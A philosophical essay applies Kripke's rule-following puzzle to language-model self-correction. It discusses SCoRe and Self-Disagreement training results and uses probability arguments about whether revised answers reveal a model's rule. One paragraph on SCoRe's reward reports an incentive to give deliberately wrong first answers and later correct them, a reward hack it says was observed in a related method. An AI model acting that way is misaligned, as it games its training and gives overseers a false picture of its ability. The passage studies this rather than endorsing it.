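Suppose Smith checks a thousand sums, and a pupil studies only her corrected answers. Asked for 19 + 19, the pupil writes 38 without having seen Smith's first answer, 28, or the 1 she forgot to carry. He may have learned to carry, or he may have learned something else that fits the thousand answers. Barman and colleagues raise this objection about any finite set of training examples. We also don't know what he would do if asked to check his work, because he has never seen Smith check hers.

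The pupil's answers will include any mistakes that Smith missed. Likewise, if the earlier model took "illegal" to exclude using a neighbour's wifi, the new model would learn that exception from the revised answers. Anthropic wrote the principles, but the new model learns from how the earlier model applied them. The resulting rule may therefore differ from what Anthropic meant, and from anything the new model would have settled on without this training.

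### Rewarding successful revision

Researchers can instead train a model to revise. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning worked poorly for this, then developed SCoRe, which uses rewards. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems from MATH. The harm and recovery rates are calculated from the paper's figures, which are shares of all problems.

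| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

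Fine-tuning on successful revisions alone gave the model no examples of leaving a right answer unchanged, and it kept changing right answers to wrong ones. When Kumar and colleagues added such examples to the paired answers, no revision turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, a result they call *behavior collapse*. If the model now keeps every answer, the correction account counts all its answers as settled, including the 45 percent that are wrong by the task standard. The account then has the odd implication that the model no longer makes mistakes.

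The researchers also found that training on the paired answers taught the model to fix the original model's mistakes rather than its own. As training went on, it got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers written by the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones.

SCoRe avoids the second problem by having the model generate new answers throughout training, and addresses the first by training in two stages. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a correct revised answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to the original model's. In the second stage, it earns rewards for both answers and a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total, leaving aside the penalties for moving away from the original model, is

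r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

With α set to 10, the reward is 2 for keeping a right answer, 11 for correcting a wrong one, −9 for making a right one wrong, and 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong. The answer key determines every reward, and therefore which ways of revising the training reinforces, even though the model doesn't see the key when it revises.

These rewards also give the model an incentive to get the first answer wrong on purpose, because 11 is more than 2. Nothing suggests that this happened on MATH, where first answers improved. But *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reports this kind of exploit in its own code, where a related method also rewards corrections. When a model writes an answer in order to withdraw it, the answer isn't a slip, and withdrawing it is no evidence of what the model was trying to do.

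Later methods include S²R, which trains checking and correcting separately, and ReVISE, which trains a model to verify its own answers. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes both as part of the same line of work. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some methods that revise often are less accurate than methods that revise more selectively.

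Abbasloo and Cheng repeated SCoRe on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and tested whether the training helped when someone argued against an answer. They used 327 questions and 17 challengers. They also tested their own method, Self-Disagreement, in which a model answers, argues against its answer, rules on the argument and answers again. The answer key determines the rewards, and the penalty for giving up a right answer is the same as for refusing a right challenge. They gave every version of a model the same challenges and the same first answers, written by the untrained model.

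| Model | Training | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Accepted a right challenge to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 24.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% |

SCoRe changed these rates only slightly, although it had improved both models' unchallenged first answers. The ability to revise after a general request doesn't seem to carry over to judging an argument. Self-Disagreement made both models much less likely to give up correct answers when challenged, but also more likely to reject correct challenges. For Qwen3-8B, the average of the two rates rose by only about five points.

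Self-Disagreement also made right answers last longer. Qwen3-8B argued against its own answers for three rounds. Before training, it was right after the last round 61.7 percent of the time, but right in all three rounds only 50.2 percent of the time. After training, the figures were 72.0 and 70.0 percent. Training apparently gave the model stable answers to questions on which its answers had varied, though three rounds can't prove that an answer is settled. If settled answers define a rule, the trained model may have a rule for those questions that the untrained model lacked.

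### Revealing a rule or replacing it

The model may have had the rule before training. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models often have the knowledge to answer a question but can't draw on it when needed. On MATH, revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe-trained model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Changing fewer right answers to wrong ones accounts for 14.4 of those points. So perhaps the training mostly taught the model to stop abandoning right answers.

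That explanation fits programming less well. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, SCoRe raised the net gain from revision by 9.2 points, and 7.3 of those points came from fixing more wrong programs.

Successful training doesn't show which rule the model followed beforehand. If the researchers had used an answer key written for quaddition, SCoRe would have rewarded the model for revising 125 to 5. The model might have learned this more slowly, but nothing in the method would have prevented it. The suggestible person in Kripke's argument presents the same problem. One could compare how easily a model learns from each key, but Kumar and colleagues trained only on correct answers.

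The correction account itself seems to imply that the rule changed. Accuracy after revision rose from 41.4 to 64.4 percent, so on at least 115 of the 500 problems, the original model's revised answer was wrong and the trained model's was right. If revised answers define the rule a model follows, the two models follow different rules on those problems. A defender could say that both follow the same rule and the original model revised badly, but would then have to accept that the original model's revised answers didn't define its rule and explain why the trained model's do.

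Guardo raises a further difficulty about whether dispositions are tied to a time. Most versions of Kripke's problem concern sums that a person has never met, but Guardo points out that the problem also arises for sums she has already done. Let "grus" be a function that gave the sum in the past but always gives 5 from now on. Even if she had answered every possible sum correctly, her answers would fit grus as well as addition. Guardo argues that if giving all those answers doesn't rule out grus, merely being disposed to give them can't rule it out either.

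Dispositions without dates can't exclude grus, so a dispositionalist could reply that hers include dates. She is disposed *now* to answer 125 if someone asks her for 68 + 57 on her fiftieth birthday. Guardo thinks that such a disposition would have to represent that day, and the sceptic could ask what makes it represent her birthday and not her wedding day. Adding dates therefore assumes the kind of meaning that dispositions were supposed to explain.

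A disposition may not need to represent a date to involve one. Milk is disposed to be sour in two weeks, yet it represents nothing. But a disposition of this kind only helps predict what the adder will say on her birthday. The sceptic wants to know which answer would then fit what she means now, and the prediction doesn't settle that, because by then she might have changed her mind or forgotten how to add.

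Language models make the dilemma more concrete. A model with fixed parameters has no calendar. Unless the prompt includes the date, its probabilities for 68 + 57 are the same today as they would be in ten years, so its dispositions don't distinguish addition from grus. A developer can add the date to the prompt and measure

P(answer | question, date)

but the model would be responding to the numerals in the prompt, whatever day it really was. The sceptic's question about the plus sign applies equally to them.

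With training, the answers change on an actual date. Suppose a company replaces a model with its SCoRe-trained successor on 1 March, and the revised answers to those 115 problems go from wrong to right. We could say that both models follow the same rule and the successor makes fewer mistakes, that the rule changed on 1 March, or that both models follow a bent rule, which requires the old answers before 1 March and the new ones from then on. All three descriptions fit everything that either model would write. The company's engineers would presumably choose the first, because they judge both models by the same answer key.

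## Revised answers as definition of the rule or as evidence of it

A single revision can also fit several descriptions. Suppose that a language model answers 38 to 19 + 19, receives the answer back with a request to check it, and changes it to 28. Llama-3.1-8B went from right to wrong in this way on 44 GSM8K problems. One could read the change in three ways:

- The model follows addition and made a slip when it checked its answer.
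- The model follows addition without carrying, as its revised answer shows, and its 38 was the slip.
- The model follows no determinate rule for this sum, so neither answer was a slip.

The answer key can't tell us which reading is true, because 19 and 19 make 38 on all of them.

This makes it harder than it looks to use such revisions against the correction account. A critic might argue:

1. If revised answers define the model's rule, its rule gives 28 for 19 + 19.
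2. The model follows addition, and addition gives 38.
3. Therefore, revised answers don't define the model's rule.

The answer key shows that addition gives 38, but it doesn't show that the model follows addition. Unless the critic has an independent reason to think it does, the critic is assuming what a defender of the account would deny.

We often have an independent reason to think that a person follows a particular rule. Suppose a pupil has added correctly for years and counts her change without trouble, but loses confidence whenever a teacher asks her to check a sum. If she changed 38 to 28 and stuck to it, most of us would say that she means addition and has lost her nerve. This seems to be a counterexample to the simplest version of the correction account. A defender of the account can refuse to count answers revised out of nervousness, but then faces the circularity objection. An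 independent reason is harder to find for a model. The prompt may contain the word "add", but a written rule doesn't settle how to apply it, and the sums in the training data fit other rules too.

The critic also needs to know that 28 is the model's settled answer. If the model would change the answer back to 38 on the next review and then keep it, the correction account implies that 28 was the slip, and the critic has no objection. Zhang ran only one round of revision, so the 44 problems wouldn't refute the account even if we knew that Llama-3.1-8B follows addition.

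### Whether the wrong revisions form a pattern

A next step is to have the model review 38 many times, along with its answers to other sums. If the model follows addition and occasionally slips, it should usually keep 38, and its wrong revisions should vary, perhaps 28 once and 37 another time. If it follows addition without carrying, it should usually change 38 to 28. It should also change 83 to 73 for 47 + 36, and 85 to 75 for 58 + 27, but keep 35 for 22 + 13, which needs no carrying. If it follows no rule, its revisions should show no such pattern.

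The temperature has to be above zero, or every repeat will give the same revision. The pattern should also appear under more than one prompt, because the wording of a request affects revisions so much.

We can always find some rule that fits the revisions, for example by listing the revised answers to the 44 problems and adding "otherwise, the ordinary answer". But that list gives us no reason to expect any particular mistake on a new problem. The rule "Add each column and drop anything you would carry" is much shorter and predicts answers to new sums, so a few more trials could prove it wrong. If a model's wrong revisions kept fitting a short rule like this, we would have to take the bent rule seriously.

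Even so, a pattern wouldn't prove that the model follows the bent rule. Smith's first answers form the same pattern, yet we want to say that she means addition and makes a systematic mistake. A model that always drops the 1 when it reviews could likewise be adding and making a systematic mistake in its reviews. We can use repeated trials to distinguish systematic behaviour from random behaviour, but not to determine which systematic behaviour is mistaken.

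### What someone judges that she intends

People can usually say what they intend without looking for evidence. Smith doesn't need to study her old worksheets to know that she is trying to add. According to Hossein Khani (2020), the philosopher Crispin Wright explains this by holding that a person's best opinions about her intentions, formed under certain optimal conditions, constitute the facts about what she intends. Under those conditions, Smith intends to add if and only if she judges that she does. Wright thinks meaning is similar enough to intention for this account to help explain meaning too.

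Wright's account, like the correction account, gives authority to Smith's considered opinion, but to her opinion about what she is trying to do rather than about 19 + 19. Suppose the nervous pupil changes 38 to 28, never changes it back, and sincerely says that she has been adding all along. If her judgement about herself is among her best, then on Wright's account she intended to add, and 28 was a mistake.

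Kripke's sceptic would ask what she means by "adding". Wright doesn't try to answer that in more basic terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes judgement as primitive. Boghossian and Alexander Miller have objected to the account. Hossein Khani replies that Boghossian wrongly reads it as an attempt to reduce intention to something else, and that Miller overlooks Wright's claim that judgements only *partly* determine intentions. Even if these replies succeed, someone who doubts that a language model means anything will also doubt that it makes judgements, and the account doesn't help settle whether it does.

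A model will readily write that it was adding, but its statement may not deserve the trust we give to Smith. For example, Qwen3-32B answered 55900 + 40560 correctly, but the answer didn't follow from the steps it had just written out.

### Everything else the speaker would say

In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman argues that Kripke attacked only theories that tie a word's meaning to one kind of disposition, such as the answers someone would give to sums. On Jackman's view, all of someone's past uses and dispositions count towards what they mean, and none is right by definition. For example, someone may be disposed to call a distant, dimly lit raccoon a "cat". This is a mistake because it conflicts with more firmly entrenched dispositions, such as calling the animal a "raccoon" in better light and agreeing that cats don't turn into raccoons when someone walks up to them.

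The model's change from 38 to 28 would then be one disposition among many. If it also answers 38 to 2 × 19, 19 to 38 − 19, and 39 to 20 + 19, then 28 conflicts with many of the other answers it would give. That conflict is the independent reason for calling the revision a slip that the critic of the correction account lacked.

The model's other answers could also depart from ordinary arithmetic. It might answer 28 to 2 × 19, and 19 to 28 − 19. Jackman considers a similar possibility for Kripke's adder. He says that if the sceptic found enough entrenched facts about her that conflicted with the answer 125, this would show that she, surprisingly, meant quaddition, not that there was no fact about what she meant.

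He allows that some meanings are partly indeterminate. Our use of "red" doesn't settle exactly where red ends, and most people don't find that paradoxical. The same could hold for a principle a model applies when it revises. Its use of "harmful" might clearly cover instructions for poisoning a neighbour but not settle whether a mild joke counts. If the model called the joke harmless and then harmful, there might be no fact about which answer was the mistake, even though the model follows a rule in the clear cases.

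Jackman also partly addresses the problem of numbers too long to add. If he saw 5 given as the sum of two enormous numbers, he would know it was wrong without calculating. He could also add 1 to an enormous number ending in 7 by changing the 7 to an 8, without reading the rest. Llama-3.2-1B could hardly add beyond 15 digits, but one could give it the same two tasks with 40-digit numbers. On this view, success would count in favour of addition, although it would leave open rules that differ from addition by a single digit, which Jackman concedes are harder for his examples to exclude.

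In a footnote, he gives revision a larger role. He favours the principle that a speaker's words have whatever meanings would make true the sentences she would still accept after an idealised revision, in which she is aware of all the conflicts between her beliefs. He adds that the rest of his argument doesn't depend on this principle.

An ordinary review prompt falls well short of that. The prompt that led the model to change 38 to 28 contained one sum and one answer, and didn't mention that 2 × 19 = 38. A better test would put "19 + 19 = 28" and "2 × 19 = 38" in the same prompt and ask the model which to give up. But models may give up different statements under different prompts, and it's unclear which prompts belong in the total. If we included an instruction to play a character who can't add, for example, we would have to explain why the character's sums count towards the model's meaning.

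### The most regular way to go on

Another answer to Kripke's sceptic appeals to differences between the rules themselves. David Lewis thought that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas someone who quadds starts doing something different. Both are fairly complicated, but Lewis called quadding "worse by a disjunction" because its definition needs a separate clause for large numbers, which makes it a less eligible thing to mean.

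Lewis's argument relies on a theory of natural properties, which he also used to explain laws of nature. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. James Shaw tries to do without the theory, using only everyday notions of regularity and uniformity. On his proposal, we start with a core of clearly good uses of "+", and the speaker means the function that continues that core most regularly. He and three critics discuss the proposal in *Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025).

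This makes an isolated mistake easy to identify. If a model gives the correct sum in thousands of cases but settles on 28 for 19 + 19, a rule that fits every answer needs an exception for that pair. The 28 is a mistake because addition needs no such exception. The list of 44 exceptions fails for the same reason.

But addition without carrying has no exceptions. Every column works the same way and has no effect on the next, so this rule is arguably more uniform than addition. Regularity helps rule out quaddition, but it doesn't seem to help determine what Smith means. Whether she means addition depends on whether her answers of 28 or her answers of 38 belong to the core.

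Shaw picks out the good uses partly by people's ordinary responses to them, such as approval and disapproval, according to Olivia Sultanescu's review, *Wittgenstein on Rules*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the symposium, he mentions that his teachers taught him with sums, and that he generally gave sums "after effort". Revised answers could therefore help to identify the core, along with training and other people's reactions. All of these favour 38 for Smith, but our model answered 28 after more effort, while its training data and its users' reactions would presumably favour 38.

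Like Jackman, Shaw accepts that we could discover we had meant something other than we thought. He imagines someone who learns that her past answers to "+" questions were products, and that a brain injury has made her confuse "+" with "×", even in memory. She should conclude that she used to mean multiplication, so the answer to "68 + 57" that fits her past meaning is 3,876.

Critics doubt that regularity can answer the sceptic. Hannah Ginsborg argues that the sceptic can ask how the adder knows she meant the most uniform continuation rather than the most "quuniform" one, which changes at 57. Oskari Kuusela objects that what counts as doing the same thing depends on the rule. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a pupil learning to add 2 writes 1000, 1004, 1008 and insists he is going on in the same way. Shaw replies that judgements of regularity need little or no justification, much like the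 judgement that 2 + 2 = 4.

Sultanescu's objection is harder to answer. She grants that the tides would be regular even if nobody had ever meant anything, but she thinks the sceptic is asking how someone's use of a sign becomes attached to a mathematical function at all. If we have to treat the core uses as already picking out part of a function, we have assumed some of what the sceptic questions. Her objection seems right, but it matters less to someone who already grants that the model means something by "+" and only wants to narrow down what it means.

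Miller objects that people know what they mean without comparing patterns. Shaw answers that a fact can help to settle what a word means without the speaker having to consult it. He describes a child who has learned to use "even" perfectly but, when asked whether 66 is even in the child's own sense of the word, keeps saying no. Shaw would conclude that the child hasn't yet understood the word "meaning". This suggests checking a model's statements about its own rule against its answers. If the model answers 38 and then 28, no statement about what it means by "19 + 19" can agree with both.

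### If no fact decides

Kripke's sceptic thinks that none of these proposals works and that no fact about any speaker decides between addition and its rivals. This is much broader than the claim that our model follows no determinate rule for 19 + 19. Someone could make the narrower claim because the model's answers to that sum keep changing, and still hold that an adder whose answers stay the same follows addition. The sceptic's doubt applies equally to that adder, so a model's changing answers don't support scepticism about rules in general.

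Guardo, in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, accepts the sceptic's conclusion that there are no standards of correctness for the use of words, but denies that this would make communication impossible. He suggests thinking of meaning in terms of agreement between people's dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, the stability of her dispositions.

On such a view, neither the model's 28 nor its 38 is a mistake by its own rule. We can still say that 28 isn't the sum, that most people would disagree with it, and that the model's answer was unstable, which may be all an engineer needs. But we would also have to stop saying that Smith made a mistake by her own standard when she forgot the 1, which is what the correction account was meant to explain.

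### What a revision is evidence of

If there is a fact about which rule someone follows, their revised answers can be evidence of that rule without defining it. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but a faulty thermometer can show a fever in someone who doesn't have one. Similarly, a model's revised answer could be evidence of its rule and still be misleading.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose a stranger answers 19 + 19, and we know she is either an adder, who follows addition, or a non-carrier, who adds without carrying. An adder mistakenly writes 28 in 5 percent of cases and otherwise writes 38. When she reviews a wrong answer, she corrects it 60 percent of the time. A non-carrier writes 28 in 95 percent of cases, and on review she changes it to 38 in 10 percent of those cases, which is a mistake by her rule.

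The stranger writes 28, reviews it, and changes it to 38. The probability of this sequence is

adder: 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

non-carrier: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

So a non-carrier is about three times as likely as a carrier to produce the sequence, even though it ends with the right answer. If carriers and non-carriers were equally common, the stranger would have a 76 percent chance of being a non-carrier. But on the correction account, she follows addition for this sum as long as she would keep the 38, regardless of how she came to write it.

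The revision alone favours the adder by six to one (0.60 to 0.10), but the first answer favours the non-carrier by nineteen to one (0.95 to 0.05), so together they favour the non-carrier. The conclusion also depends on what we knew beforehand. If nine in ten people were adders, the chance that this stranger is one would be about 74 percent, even after she wrote 28 and changed it to 38.

### Reviewing an answer that someone else supplies

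So far, we have seen what the stranger does with 28. We can learn more by writing 38 on a clean page, without telling her whether it's right, and asking her to review that. Suppose an adder would keep it 95 percent of the time and change it to 28 otherwise. A non-carrier would keep it only 20 percent of the time, because by her rule it is wrong. If the stranger keeps it, the combined probabilities are

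adder: 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285

non-carrier: 0.095 × 0.20 = 0.019

The evidence now favours the adder by three to two. If she changed the supplied 38 to 28, it would favour the non-carrier by about fifty to one.

Supplying an answer also shows who isn't checking at all. If Smith added 10 whenever someone asked if she was sure, she would change 28 to 38, but she would also change a supplied 38 to 48. Someone who copies whatever is on the page would keep the supplied 38, but also her own 28.

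Comparing non-carriers only with adders who rarely slip leaves out people like Smith, who follow addition, nearly always forget the 1, and often notice when they check. Suppose the stranger does four different sums, each with a carry, and each time drops the 1 and then puts it back. If the same rates apply and the sums are independent, the odds in favour of the non-carrier rise to about a hundred to one, even though it would be very strange for a non-carrier to repair every sum.

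| | Adder who rarely slips | Adder like Smith | Non-carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 28 first | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Changes her own 28 to 38 | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Keeps a supplied 38 | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| Does all three | 2.85% | 54.15% | 1.9% |

Smith's first answers are exactly like a non-carrier's, so only the reviews can distinguish the two, and together they favour Smith by more than twenty-eight to one. But the first answer is the best single piece of evidence for distinguishing a non-carrier from an adder who rarely slips. Whether first or revised answers are better evidence therefore depends on which possibilities are still open.

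The model that went from 38 to 28 turns out to be a hard case. If its own 38 gets the same treatment as a supplied one, the probabilities are

adder who rarely slips: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

adder like Smith: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

non-carrier: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

This is strong evidence against an adder like Smith, but it barely distinguishes the adder who rarely slips from the non-carrier. The first answer favours the adder by nineteen to one and the revision favours the non-carrier by sixteen to one, so they nearly cancel out. With these numbers, a single right-to-wrong revision gives almost no evidence about whether the revision or the first answer was the slip.

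### Where the probabilities would come from

Models are in one way easier to test than people. A person shown 38 might remember that she wrote 28 a minute ago, but a model without memory between conversations can be shown 38 in a new conversation with no trace of its earlier answer. Researchers can also put the 38 where the model's own answer would go, which matters because models often treat an error differently when it appears in a user's message. With an open-weight model, they can calculate the probability of each revision instead of estimating it from repeated trials.

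It's harder to say what a model *would* do if it followed addition. We can't get these numbers from measured harm and recovery rates, because those rates combine many questions and describe what models did, whatever rule they were following. We could assume that a model following addition slips rarely, or that it slips as often as Smith, and the result of the calculation depends heavily on which we choose. A model could also follow addition, drop the 1 at nearly every sum, and be as bad at reviewing as the non-carrier. Its answers would then match hers exactly, and we couldn't tell them apart however many reviews we ran.

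The assumption that adders tend to revise towards the sum also needs a defence. We have good reason to believe it about people, because we already think we know who is adding. For models, the reason might come from the rest of their use, as Jackman would suggest. A defender of the correction account could reply that the link holds by definition, because following addition consists in revising towards the sum. But then someone who settled on 38 couldn't be a non-carrier who slipped, and it would be a mistake to include that possibility in the table.

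Quaddition raises a different problem because it gives the same answer as addition for 19 + 19, so a quadder would match an adder in every row of the table. Testing larger numbers would exclude the original version, with its break at 57, but not a version whose break lies beyond every number we test. To prefer addition, we would have to judge it more likely from the start, perhaps because it is simpler or more regular. Kripke rejected this kind of appeal to simplicity. In a passage Sultanescu quotes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he asks what it could mean to call one hypothesis more probable because it is simpler if we don't understand what either hypothesis states. Kripke could still use the probabilities in the table to bet on whether the stranger will write 28 or 38 next.
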